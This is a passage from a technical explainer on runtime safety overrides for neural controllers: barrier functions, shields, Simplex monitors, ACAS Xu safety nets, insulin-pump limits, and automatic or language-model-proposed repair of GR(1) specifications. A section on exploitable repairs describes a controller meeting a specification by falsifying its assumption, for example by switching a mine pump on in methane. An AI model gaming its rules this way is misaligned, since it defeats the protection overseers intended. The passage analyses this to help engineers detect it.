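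For the cruise control, a natural choice is the spare distance, h = p − v²/(2b). Braking at u lowers v by u every second, while the gap shrinks by v every second, so dh/dt = −v + v · u/b. The condition becomes

u ≥ b · (1 − γh/v)

At 20 m/s and 41 m, the spare distance is 1 m. With γ = 1 per second, the car must brake at at least 4.75 m/s². The override picks the permitted action closest to the network's, so it raises the braking from 2 to 4.75 m/s². For a machine with several actuators, it finds the closest action by solving a small optimisation problem at every decision.

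The condition assumes that the override can correct the action continuously. With γ = 4, it requires only 4 m/s² of braking. If the car brakes at that rate for half a second, it has 31.5 m left at a closing speed of 18 m/s, but it needs 32.4 m to stop. Engineers therefore have to account for the decision interval when they choose γ.

The designs begin to act at very different distances. This table assumes a closing speed of 20 m/s and a network that doesn't brake at all:

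| Override | Starts to act below | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks only an immediate collision | 10 m | Full braking, too late |
| Blocks entry into the losing set | 50 m | Just enough braking |
| Simplex monitor | 54 m | Full braking |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 | 60 m | Light braking that increases gradually |
| Barrier function, γ = 0.5 | 80 m | The same, but earlier and gentler |

### Shields

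If there is no simple formula for a system's losing set, a program can compute the set by solving a safety game, in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks the worst possible outcome. The program starts with the forbidden states, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the run into the set whatever the controller does, until there are none left to add. In the fifth round, it would add the cruise-control state with 31.25 m left, because even full braking leads to contact during the fifth half-second.

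A shield allows only actions that keep the system outside this set. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to connect a shield to a controller. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces any action that isn't permitted. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest estimated reward.

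A classical shield of this kind is useful when a rule must never be broken, because it keeps every controller safe and never interferes with one that already obeys the rule. Both properties hold only within the model engineers use to compute the shield.

Much of the work is building that model. Engineers have to describe the environment in a formal language and write a translation from the controller's inputs to the model's states. They can leave out features that don't affect the rule, which may shrink the model considerably. Pranger and Könighofer's tool still has to list each remaining state, which limits it to small state spaces.

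Designers can also use a shield while retraining the controller. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield, it earned a high reward early and fell in only a few times. However, a post-shield can distort training because, when it overrides the agent, the agent sees the result of an action it didn't choose.

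### Override rules written by hand

When engineers know which behaviour they want to prevent, they can write a rule that overrides the controller. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, proposes writing such rules for neural networks as scenarios, which are short descriptions of what should or shouldn't happen in a given situation. The rules are meant to be readable but expressive enough to make the system safer.

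This approach would suit DeepRM, the job scheduler that fails to wait when no machine is free. The rule "if nothing is free, wait" would correct both of DeepRM's known violations without retraining.

A hand-written rule covers only the situations its author thought of, and it's easy to get wrong when the danger develops over time. For example, "Brake fully when the gap reaches 40 m" seems sensible for a car closing at 20 m/s but acts far too late at 25 m/s, when stopping takes 62.5 m. Rules can also conflict, as when one requires braking and another forbids sudden stops, so engineers have to check them together, as they would any other specification.

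### ACAS Xu: using the network only where a proof exists

Engineers can also use a verifier's results to decide where an override should act. The ACAS Xu networks replace a large lookup table, so engineers can use the table as the specification. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues describe a hybrid that uses the networks where a verifier has proved that they agree with the table. Elsewhere it uses a stored extract of the table, called the safety net.

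They divided the possible inputs into boxes with corners at the table's grid points. For each box, a verifier checked whether the table could also give every advisory the network could give there. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast approximate tool, which took about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then spent two to three days on the boxes DeepPoly couldn't settle. Any box without a proof went into the safety net, so a false alarm uses only a little extra memory.

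*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of a study that fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only the case with no time left before vertical separation is lost. This reduced the problem to 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. In the two best designs, the networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The safety nets took up 162 kB and 39 kB, and the networks roughly 122 MB and 218 MB. The original 45 networks needed less than 3 MB, so the two sets of figures for network size probably don't cover the same things.

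Christensen and colleagues also built their own version for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the table at every grid point and stored each disagreement:

| System | Points where the networks agree | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
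| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, whereas a full table needs at least 4 GiB. An answer took less than 60 microseconds on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second. In the vertical system, just over 2% of the points account for almost all of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system's total to about 20 MiB.

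A worse network makes a hybrid like this larger, but the hybrid still follows the table just as closely. This is a big advantage over retraining, where any remaining error is a violation.

The new guarantee applies only at grid points, whereas the 2021 study proved agreement across whole boxes. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point before answering. The original table-based system interpolates between points, so its advice may differ there. The simplified systems are also much smaller than the full ACAS Xu. Each part of the horizontal system has 53,792 grid points, compared with an estimated 1.2 billion for a corresponding part of the full system.

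Agreement with the table doesn't prove that aircraft will stay apart, since the hybrid repeats any bad advice in the table. Bak and Tran (2022) note that proving collision avoidance requires analyzing the closed loop.

Most learned controllers don't have a complete table to fall back on, but a shield can apply the same idea. Pranger and Könighofer cite a 2024 method by Corsi, Amir and colleagues that activates a shield only in regions that a verifier identified as unsafe.

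### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, however small the probability. For a drone in gusty wind, this could rule out almost every action. Designers can instead limit the probability that a run ever reaches a forbidden state. To calculate that probability, they need a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

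Even if each action's risk is limited, the total risk can grow large over a run. Pranger and Könighofer define an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Limiting this risk to zero is the same as applying the losing-set test. With a limit of 1%, a controller could take a 1% risk at every decision, and after 100 decisions the probability of a violation would be 63%.

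Heck and colleagues prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 100%, no shield can always enforce the limit without sometimes blocking a controller that already respects it. Their example works like a coin toss that leads to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door. The limit on the probability of death is 50%. A controller that takes the fatal door in only one room is within the limit, but one that takes it in both rooms always dies. In either room, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the other. If the shield allows the fatal door in both rooms, a controller that always takes it will break the limit. If the shield blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with an acceptable controller that takes it only there.

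Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that enforce the limit while blocking as little as possible. The online version starts as a classical shield. After each run, it rechecks the actions it blocked and allows one only if even the riskiest controller that could then get through would still respect the limit. It updates only between runs because changing the shield during a run can break the guarantee.

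The offline version learns from recorded runs instead. Heck and colleagues tested both on small simulated tasks, including controllers trained for reward with no regard for safety. With a 20% limit on the probability of a violation, the shields allowed these shares of the controllers' actions:

| Task | Risk with no shield | Classical shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
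| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2% | 94% | 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 87% | 91% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 21% | 54% | 66% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 16% | 73% | 74% |

In the corridor, the controller was already within the risk limit, but the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. The new shields removed nearly all of that interference. An older type of probabilistic shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set amount, allowed almost every action in the power-management and small drone tasks but left the risk above the limit in both.

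A 20% chance of disaster would be unacceptable in most real uses, and the advantage shrinks as the limit gets stricter. With a 1% limit on the small drone map, the offline shield allowed 22% of the same controller's actions and the classical shield allowed 21%. For a controller trained to be cautious, the figures were 83% and 55%. So a probabilistic shield may work best with a controller that rarely takes risks.

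### When the probabilities are uncertain

Heck and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right. In practice, engineers usually estimate them from data. If a robot doesn't slip in 100 trials, the simplest estimate is that it never slips, and a shield built on that estimate would not account for slips. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval still allows a slip probability of up to 3.6%.

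Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from probability intervals instead. At each decision, the shield uses the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. It also tracks a violation budget, which is the remaining allowed probability of breaking the rule. Before each step, the controller assigns a share of this budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these shares must not exceed the remaining budget.

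Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action leads to a risky state with a probability of 10% and otherwise to a safe one. The controller could assign a budget of 50% to the risky state and 0% to the safe one, since 10% of 50% is 5%. If the probability of reaching the risky state could be as high as 20%, the controller could assign that state at most 25%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller their shield permits is safe, and that under certain conditions the best safe controller loses almost nothing by following the shield. This is compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues because the two shields receive different information. In the coin-toss example, a controller with a budget has to specify before the toss which room will get the whole allowance, which gives the shield the information that Heck and colleagues' shield lacks. A controller trained without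 budgets doesn't specify this, so the approach suits a controller trained together with its shield.

In experiments with 95% confidence, the shields met the required safety level in three families of simulated tasks. Shields built on simple estimates often failed to meet it when data were limited. The proofs are stronger evidence than these measurements, which are fairly rough because each evaluation used only 15 runs and the results are averages over three repetitions.

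With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. More data narrowed them and allowed higher rewards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real machine.

### How overrides fail

All these designs can fail if the model of the environment is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 66.7 m, and a filter designed for 5 m/s² will allow many states from which a crash is certain. Engineers can design for the worst braking they expect, or compare the measured deceleration with the model and switch to a more cautious filter when the two disagree. But the second approach works only for assumptions that someone decided to monitor. As Lukina (2023) notes in *Combining Runtime Monitoring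 and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, a monitor may not recognise anything beyond its specification, and it needs to adapt if that specification changes after a failure. (Some shields can repair their own specification during operation.)

Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the sensor reads 41 m when the true gap is 40 m, the filter commands braking of only 4.5 m/s² when the car needs full braking. When the errors have known limits, engineers can calculate the required gap from the worst combination. For errors of up to 1 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in the speed, the car needs a measured gap of 43 m instead of 40 m. No margin helps if the sensor misses the other car. The override needs a second, independent sensor for that case, because otherwise one fault can make both the network and the override fail.

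Sometimes there is no safe action left, for example when another car cuts in 30 m ahead while the closing speed is 20 m/s. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then falls back on the least risky action. Full braking would reduce the collision speed from 20 to 10 m/s but wouldn't prevent the collision. With a barrier function, the optimisation has no solution in such a state, so engineers usually allow the smallest possible violation of the condition.

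The fallback can be dangerous too. Full braking may avoid the car in front but cause a collision with a lorry behind. Engineers have to check the fallback against all the rules, from every state in which it might take over. They also have to base the handover boundary on the fallback's actual performance. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that waits until 40 m remain will hand over too late.

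A Simplex system may also switch back and forth between its two controllers. The fallback brakes until the gap is large enough, the network takes over and speeds up, and the fallback brakes again. This is uncomfortable and can make some systems unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. The usual solution is to use two thresholds. For example, the fallback might take over when the gap falls below 54 m and hand back control only when it exceeds 70 m.

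Excessive caution is harder to fix. Better models and sensors allow smaller safety margins, and a probabilistic limit can help if some risk is acceptable. But if the rule itself is too strict, an override will still enforce it every time. In sepsis, for example, an override that always treated low blood pressure would reverse justified decisions to withhold treatment as well as mistaken ones. Designers can record how often an override intervenes and how each intervention affects performance, to help them choose a repair.

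### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later widened it to aircraft systems in general. The approach, called run-time assurance, places a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a "complex function", which could be a neural network.

Certifying a neural network for a safety-critical role is difficult because the usual methods require engineers to trace each part of a program to a requirement. Under run-time assurance, the main safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, which can be simple enough for those methods. Engineers still have to show that the monitor acts while recovery is possible. The standard gives a structure for that argument, but they have to work out the losing set for their own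 aircraft.

### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery raises the same problem in medicine. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm sets the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. A common lower safety limit for glucose is 70 mg/dL.

A pump can't remove insulin once it has been delivered, and insulin acts for several hours, so stopping delivery when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL may be too late. Many commercial systems stop or reduce delivery when they predict low glucose, and they account for insulin still active from earlier doses.

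Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. Glucose is now 180 mg/dL, and one unit is still active. Ignoring food and the body's own glucose production, a further dose of d units keeps glucose at or above the limit if

180 − 50 · (1 + d) ≥ 70

so d can be at most 1.2 units. If a learned controller proposed 3 units, a safety layer could reduce the dose to 1.2 and leave smaller doses alone.

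The failures described above have medical counterparts. Exercise can make the patient more sensitive to insulin, so the assumed drop of 50 mg/dL per unit may be too low. Lying on the sensor during sleep can produce a falsely low reading and stop delivery unnecessarily. With glucose at 150 and two units still active, the forecast is 50, and an insulin-only pump has no safe action, so it has to warn the patient to eat some sugar as well as stop delivery. Stopping insulin is safe only for a short time, because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without it for hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The safety layer therefore needs a rule for when to restart delivery.

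## Revising the rules and assumptions

When the specification itself is at fault, the designers have to revise the knowledge base. They can make three kinds of change:

- They can correct a formula that doesn't match what the expert meant.
- They can change an assumption about the environment.
- They can weaken a rule, so that the controller may do something the old rule forbade.

Correcting a formula doesn't change the expert's rule, but engineers have to run the verifier again because the corrected formula may be harder or easier to satisfy.

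The rest of this section is about how to change assumptions and rules. (Whether a rule deserves to be weakened is a separate question.)

### Weaker rules and weaker assumptions

One formula is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and at least one more behaviour. For example, "never exceed 60 km/h" is weaker than "never exceed 50 km/h". Weakening a rule makes the controller's task easier, because more of its possible behaviours count as correct.

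Weakening an assumption makes the task harder, because the controller must obey the rules in every environment the assumptions permit. For example, a car travels at 30 m/s behind another at 10 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 5 m/s². If the lead car never slows down, a gap of 40 m is enough. If a weaker assumption lets the lead car also brake at up to 5 m/s², it can stop within 10 m, while the rear car needs 90 m, so the gap must be at least 80 m. A car that starts 60 m behind could satisfy the old specification but not the new one.

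Correcting a false assumption can therefore leave a set of rules that no controller can satisfy. The designers then have to weaken a rule as well.

### The mine pump

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with a standard example, a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Sensors report whether the water is high and whether methane is present. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion, so there are two rules:

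- If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step.
- If methane is present, the pump must be off at the next step.

There are also two assumptions:

- After two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- High water and methane never occur together.

These assumptions make the controller's task simple. But if high water and methane do occur together, the rules require the pump to be both on and off at the next step. A shield computed from this specification has no defined behaviour then.

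The specification is written in GR(1), or Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a restricted form of Linear Temporal Logic. A GR(1) specification requires the rules to hold as long as the assumptions do. Both the rules and the assumptions can contain starting conditions, conditions on every step and conditions that must keep recurring. A program can compute a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time. For unrestricted Linear Temporal Logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

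The repair procedure runs while the system operates:

1. A monitor compares each step with the assumptions. When high water and methane coincide, it pauses the learned controller and passes the recorded run to the repair program.
2. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, weakens the assumptions until they permit the recorded run. The simplest way is to delete the assumption that failed.
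3. Spectra, a tool that computes controllers from GR(1) specifications, checks whether any controller can satisfy the old rules under the new assumptions. If one can, the rules stay as they are.
4. Otherwise, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation whatever the controller does. Here, the environment only has to produce high water and methane together. ILASP then weakens the rules so that the resulting run no longer counts as a violation. This step repeats until some controller can satisfy the specification.
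5. Spectra computes a new shield, and the learned controller resumes.

For the mine pump, the procedure changes the water rule from G(highwater → X pump) to

G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump)

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new assumptions permit the recorded run, that some controller can satisfy the new specification, and that neither the assumptions nor the rules have become stronger. Meeting these conditions is weak evidence that the repair is good, because a specification with no rules would also meet them. The search does, however, try smaller changes first.

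The procedure could also have restored realizability by weakening the methane rule, so that the pump keeps running in methane when the water is high. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the water rule because pumping in methane is highly dangerous. The formulas don't contain that fact, so someone who knows about mines has to supply it.

Another version adds a third rule, that high water must always clear eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane may persist forever. This version therefore assumes that two consecutive methane-free steps keep recurring, which gives the pump time to work. A monitor can never show that this assumption has failed, because the methane might still clear later. It can only warn that the wait has been long. If engineers know how long methane lasts in a particular mine, they could instead assume a time limit, which a monitor can check.

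### How well the repaired shield worked

Georgescu and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulated mine where the price of electricity switches between 1 and 4. The controller loses points for using electricity, for switching the pump and for letting the water get high. It can save money by pumping early, while electricity is cheap. High water and methane never coincided during training, but they could in deployment.

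The table shows some of the deployment results. The fixed controllers follow one strategy computed from the specification and do not learn. The static shield enforces both original rules where it can, and lets the network's action through when the rules conflict. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are training methods designed to keep violations below a limit without a shield.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules | Actions overridden |
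|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, original rules | −821 | 0% | – |
| Fixed, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| Learned, no shield | −672 | 0% | – |
| Learned, static shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Learned, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% | – |

The adaptive shield earned only slightly less reward than the static one, and all its runs complied with the rules. The static shield scored zero for compliance because a single bad step fails a run, but the controller spent about 99% of its time in states where the rules could still be satisfied. In the remaining states, where a shield matters most, the static shield did not intervene, and the network ran the pump in methane.

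Controllers trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian followed the rules in every training run but in almost none after deployment. They had learned to comply in a mine where the two hazards never occurred together, and that behavior did not transfer to deployment.

Much of the gap between −1,018 and −765 probably comes from learning rather than the repair, because the controller that scored −1,018 can't learn at what times electricity is cheap. A fairer comparison would give the learned controller a shield built from the repaired rules from the start, but the mine-pump experiment doesn't include that comparison. The override rates are also hard to interpret. The static and adaptive shields should act alike except when high water and methane coincide, and the adaptive shield has more reason to intervene then. Yet its override rate was about half the static shield's.

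### Seaquest: when the repair could come too late

The second test does include a shield with the repaired rules built in. It uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption permanently doubles once the supply falls to 48 of its 64 units.

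After the repair program removed the false assumption, no controller could satisfy all the rules. The program kept the rule against running out of oxygen and deleted the duty to rescue divers at the two deepest of four levels. A hand calculation supports this choice. At the submarine's speed, round trips to the four levels take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps. A full oxygen supply normally lasts 64 steps but only 32 at the doubled rate of use, so the submarine can't reach either of the two deepest levels and return before the oxygen runs out.

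The adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every test run, as did the shield that had the repaired rules from the start. The unrepaired static shield failed in every run. The adaptive shield scored 59 on average and the pre-repaired one scored 76, but with only five training runs each, this difference is well within the margin of error. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also avoided running out of oxygen, but only by playing so cautiously that they scored about 20.

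The timing of the rate change in this test made repair easier. When the supply fell to 48 units, the submarine had been underwater for only 16 steps and could still get back. If the rate had doubled at 40 units instead, the submarine could have been at the bottom, 23 steps from the surface, and would have needed 46 units to return. The original shield would have allowed that dive, and no later repair could have undone it. The submarine could then have satisfied only a specification with a weaker oxygen rule.

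### The bus arbiter: a repair that discards too much

An automatic repair can also give up a rule unnecessarily. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, show this with an arbiter, a component that controls which of two devices on a chip may use a shared connection, the bus. Someone else can lock the arbiter. It has four rules:

- If device 1 requests access, it eventually gets it.
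- If device 2 requests access, it eventually gets it.
- While the arbiter is locked, neither device has access.
- The two devices never have access at the same time.

The specification assumes that nobody ever locks the arbiter, but in deployment somebody does. An earlier repair method, by Buckworth and colleagues, deletes both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. A controller can satisfy the remaining specification, but it ignores the lock.

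This is far more than the observation justifies, because one locked step doesn't mean the arbiter will stay locked forever. If the assumption becomes "the arbiter is always unlocked again eventually", the controller can hold each request until the next unlocked step, and all four rules can be kept. The earlier method couldn't find this repair because it never replaced "always" with "again and again".

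Georgescu and colleagues therefore search through a wider range of changes. Their program can weaken a formula in three ways:

- It can add a condition, as in "if the water is high *and there is no methane*, pump".
- It can add a permitted alternative to what the formula requires.
- It can require something to happen eventually instead of immediately.

For comparison, a baseline that only deletes whole formulas finds two repairs for the mine pump. Dropping the methane rule produces a controller that runs the pump all the time, and dropping the water rule produces one that never pumps. Adding a condition avoids both extremes because it changes the controller's behavior only when high water and methane coincide.

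### Choosing between repairs

When several repairs work, Georgescu and colleagues propose these criteria for choosing one:

- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, prefer the one with stronger rules, because it keeps more of what the designers originally wanted.
- If they have equivalent rules, prefer the one with stronger assumptions.
- If both the rules and the assumptions of one repair are stronger, prefer that repair.
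- If neither set of rules is stronger than the other, keep both repairs and let an expert choose.

The preference for stronger assumptions is unusual, since engineers normally want the weakest assumptions possible so that the system works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single unexpected event is too little evidence for a sweeping change. If a repair weakens the assumptions to permit many events that nobody has seen, and the next surprise isn't among them, the designers have to weaken the assumptions again. The assumptions may then permit so much that no controller can obey the rules, and the designers lose a rule that a more careful first repair might have saved.

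Narrow assumptions have a drawback that the criteria don't measure. More events violate them, and each violation suspends the guarantee until the next repair is finished. In a mine or a car, that interval could be dangerous. Engineers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by recording the narrow assumptions but running the more tolerant controller, because a controller that obeys the rules under weak assumptions also obeys them under stronger, narrower ones.

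By these criteria, the wider search found a better repair than the baseline did on all five small specifications tested. For the arbiter, its repair kept all four rules. The repair assumed that every lock eventually ends and that locks occur only when no device is requesting or using the bus, which matches the single lock observed.

The search is slow, though. For the mine pump, which has only three variables, the program examined 4,571 specifications. Of these, 3,762 were realizable, and 1,218 of those were genuinely different. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method too slow to use during operation, so they suggest predicting likely failures and preparing the repairs beforehand.

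### Repairs that a controller can exploit

A controller can sometimes satisfy a GR(1) specification by making one of the assumptions false, because the rules then no longer apply. A repair program may accept such a specification as realizable.

The mine-pump repair in the 2026 paper seems to have this flaw. Georgescu and colleagues report that it preserves all the original rules, but the specification they list has a weaker methane rule. It allows the pump to run in the step after methane is present if that step has both high water and methane. The new assumption is that high water and methane never occur together *while the pump is on*.

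Suppose high water and methane appear together, and the controller then sets the pump for that step. If it leaves the pump off, both hazards may clear by the next step. The water rule would then require the pump to be on, and the methane rule would require it to be off. If the controller switches the pump on straight away, the assumption is false and the specification no longer requires anything. So the controller can satisfy this specification only by starting the pump in methane, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

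Another repair that the paper suggests for the arbiter has a similar problem. It adds the assumption that the arbiter is unlocked whenever a device has access, which permits a lock that never ends. If a request is pending during such a lock, the controller can grant it only by breaking both the assumption and the rule about locks.

Engineers can test for this flaw by checking whether the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. The assumption "Two steps of pumping bring the water down" passes because the water responds after the pump has run. "High water and methane never coincide while the pump is on" fails because the controller can switch the pump on after both have appeared.

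### Moving a numerical limit

In Signal Temporal Logic, rules contain numbers, so the natural repair is often to change a limit. Ghosh and colleagues, whose example of two cars at an intersection appeared earlier, built a tool that turns a specification into constraints for an optimisation solver. If the constraints have no solution, the solver finds a conflicting subset in which removing any one constraint would end the conflict. The tool traces these constraints back to the parts of the formula they came from. It then adds slack, the amount by which each limit may move, and finds the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable.

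In the intersection example, the other car is inside the 1 m square from about 0.71 to 1.22 seconds after the start. The controlled car can wait for it to leave only if it accelerates at 0.67 m/s² or less, so the lower limit on acceleration would have to fall by 0.83 m/s², from 1.5 m/s². To cross first, the controlled car would need to accelerate at 6 m/s², so the upper limit would have to rise by 3.5 m/s². Reducing the lower limit, which lets the car start more slowly, is the smaller change.

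The solver could also shrink the square. If the controlled car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the two cars are never both within 14 cm of the centre, so moving each edge of the square inward by 0.36 m would satisfy the formula. Since 0.36 is less than 0.83, a solver that only compares numbers would relax the collision rule instead of the acceleration limit. As with logical losses, the units differ, so designers have to specify which limits may change and how to weigh one change against another.

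### Preparing several models in advance

The GR(1) repairs start only after an assumption has failed. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) instead prepare several models of the environment in advance and keep the controller safe under all of them until observations rule some out.

Each model consists of equations for how the environment moves, a control program that limits the available actions, a safety rule, and a proof that the control program enforces the rule. A verification-preserving model update changes the model and its proof together. If an update adds a disturbance to the equations, for example, the control program needs a larger safety margin, and the proof needs new steps to show that the margin is big enough. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the result. Other updates insert a measured value for an unknown quantity, replace a worst-case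 bound with a closer approximation, let an obstacle once assumed to be stationary move in a circle, or derive simple equations of motion from recorded data. The updates change the designers' assumptions and what follows from them, but not the safety rule.

While the machine runs, the learning algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It finds the actions that are safe under every remaining model.
2. It takes one of them.
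3. It eliminates any model that can't explain what happened next.

Suppose a car's brakes deliver an unknown multiple p of the commanded deceleration, and the designers prepare models with p = 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Full braking, commanded at 5 m/s², would give 4, 5 or 6 m/s². The car needs a gap of 50, 40 or 33 m to brake from a closing speed of 20 m/s, so at first it has to keep a gap of 50 m. If it brakes gently, with a commanded deceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second, its speed falls by 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 m/s depending on p. A drop of 0.6 m/s rules out the two weaker models, and the car can safely shorten the gap to 33 m.

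A car that never brakes would learn nothing about p and would have to keep the 50 m gap. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a version of the algorithm that sometimes favours actions likely to eliminate a model. They prove that this version will almost surely eliminate a wrong model eventually, provided every state has a safe action that would show the model is wrong.

The safety theorem states that the system never breaks the safety rule if one of the initial models is accurate and, in every state the system reaches, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. This holds because the algorithm never eliminates the accurate model, so every action it takes is safe in the real environment.

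The test works only if one of the models is accurate. On a wet road with p = 0.6, gentle braking would lower the car's speed by only 0.3 m/s, which would eliminate all three models. The designers would then know that something is wrong, but the car may already be too close. A worse case is a road where the tyres grip normally under gentle braking but slide under full braking, because the test would confirm p = 1 and give no warning. Noisy sensors can also eliminate the right model, since an error of 0.1 m/s is enough to confuse it with a neighbouring one.

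Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated cruise control with an unknown multiplier of this kind, which changed between runs. The algorithm had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single model, and it earned more reward. In a second test, a car crossed an intersection and then approached a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step into the crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of models at the start of each part of the drive because what it had learned about the intersection didn't apply to the pedestrian.

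These experiments show that the algorithm works when the theorem's conditions hold, which they did here because the designers put the right model in the set. They don't show how often designers would include the right model for a real road. Fulton and Platzer also translated the safety checks into Python by hand, so the proofs don't cover the exact program they ran.

This approach protects the system before anyone knows which assumption is right, but only against differences the designers anticipated. GR(1) repair can respond to a combination nobody anticipated, as long as the specification has variables to describe it, but only after it has occurred. A mine operator could use both, preparing for likely faults and using GR(1) repair for the rest.

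### Edits proposed by language models

A language model can also propose the revision, in place of ILASP. Designers give the model the specification, the run that violated it and the counter-strategy, and ask for an edit. The verifier still accepts or rejects each edit, and a rejected edit goes back to the model with the reason.

A language model is attractive here because it has some knowledge of the subject. It can connect the word "methane" with explosions and propose weakening the water rule, whereas a program that handles only the formulas has no basis for preferring either repair. Georgescu and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, in which priorities among the rules would be derived from principles that the people responsible express in ordinary language, such as a manufacturer's requirements or the law.

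The verifier's check is only as good as its list of conditions. Suppose it applies the conditions that Georgescu and colleagues prove for their own repairs. This is how four possible edits to the mine-pump specification would fare. Each one also deletes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide:

| Proposed edit | Verdict | Is it a good repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump after high water only if there is no methane | Accept | Yes |
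| Delete the methane rule | Accept | No, it allows pumping in methane |
| Keep both rules unchanged | Reject, no controller can obey them | No |
| Weaken the water rule and assume that methane always clears within three steps | Reject, it adds an assumption | Only if it is true of this mine |

The verifier detects the contradiction but accepts the most dangerous edit, because deleting a rule always makes a specification easier to satisfy. Designers can prevent this by marking certain rules as fixed, so that the verifier rejects any edit that weakens them. The last edit adds an assumption. Banning all such additions would be too strict, because a specification sometimes needs a new assumption, as it did for the rule about clearing high water. But no verifier can establish from the formulas how long methane lasts in a particular mine, so someone has to measure it.

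A fluent explanation can make a bad edit look reasonable, so the expert should also see a run that the old specification forbade and the new one permits. If the edit deletes the methane rule, this run would show the pump starting in methane, and a mining engineer would quickly reject it.

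## When relaxing a domain rule is justified

Designers can always make a failing controller pass a check by weakening the rule it breaks. As the mine pump example showed, the controller can pass even when weakening the rule is dangerous. Designers therefore need evidence from outside the formulas to justify relaxing a rule, and what counts as evidence depends on why experts adopted it.

### What backs a rule

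| Backing | Example | What could overturn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A car closing at speed v needs a gap of v²/(2b) | Nothing overturns the physics, but a measurement can correct b |
| Hazard limit | Never run the pump in methane | Tests showing that the harm doesn't occur, or starts at a different level |
| Legal duty | Stop completely at a stop sign | A change in the law, or an exception the law already contains |
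| Professional guideline | Aim for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg in septic shock | Clinical trials, followed by a revised guideline |
| Rule of thumb | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice for a distant, slow intruder | Experts who examine the counterexample and accept the behaviour |
| Proxy | Stay close to the path of a recorded expert drive | A direct measurement of what the proxy stands for |

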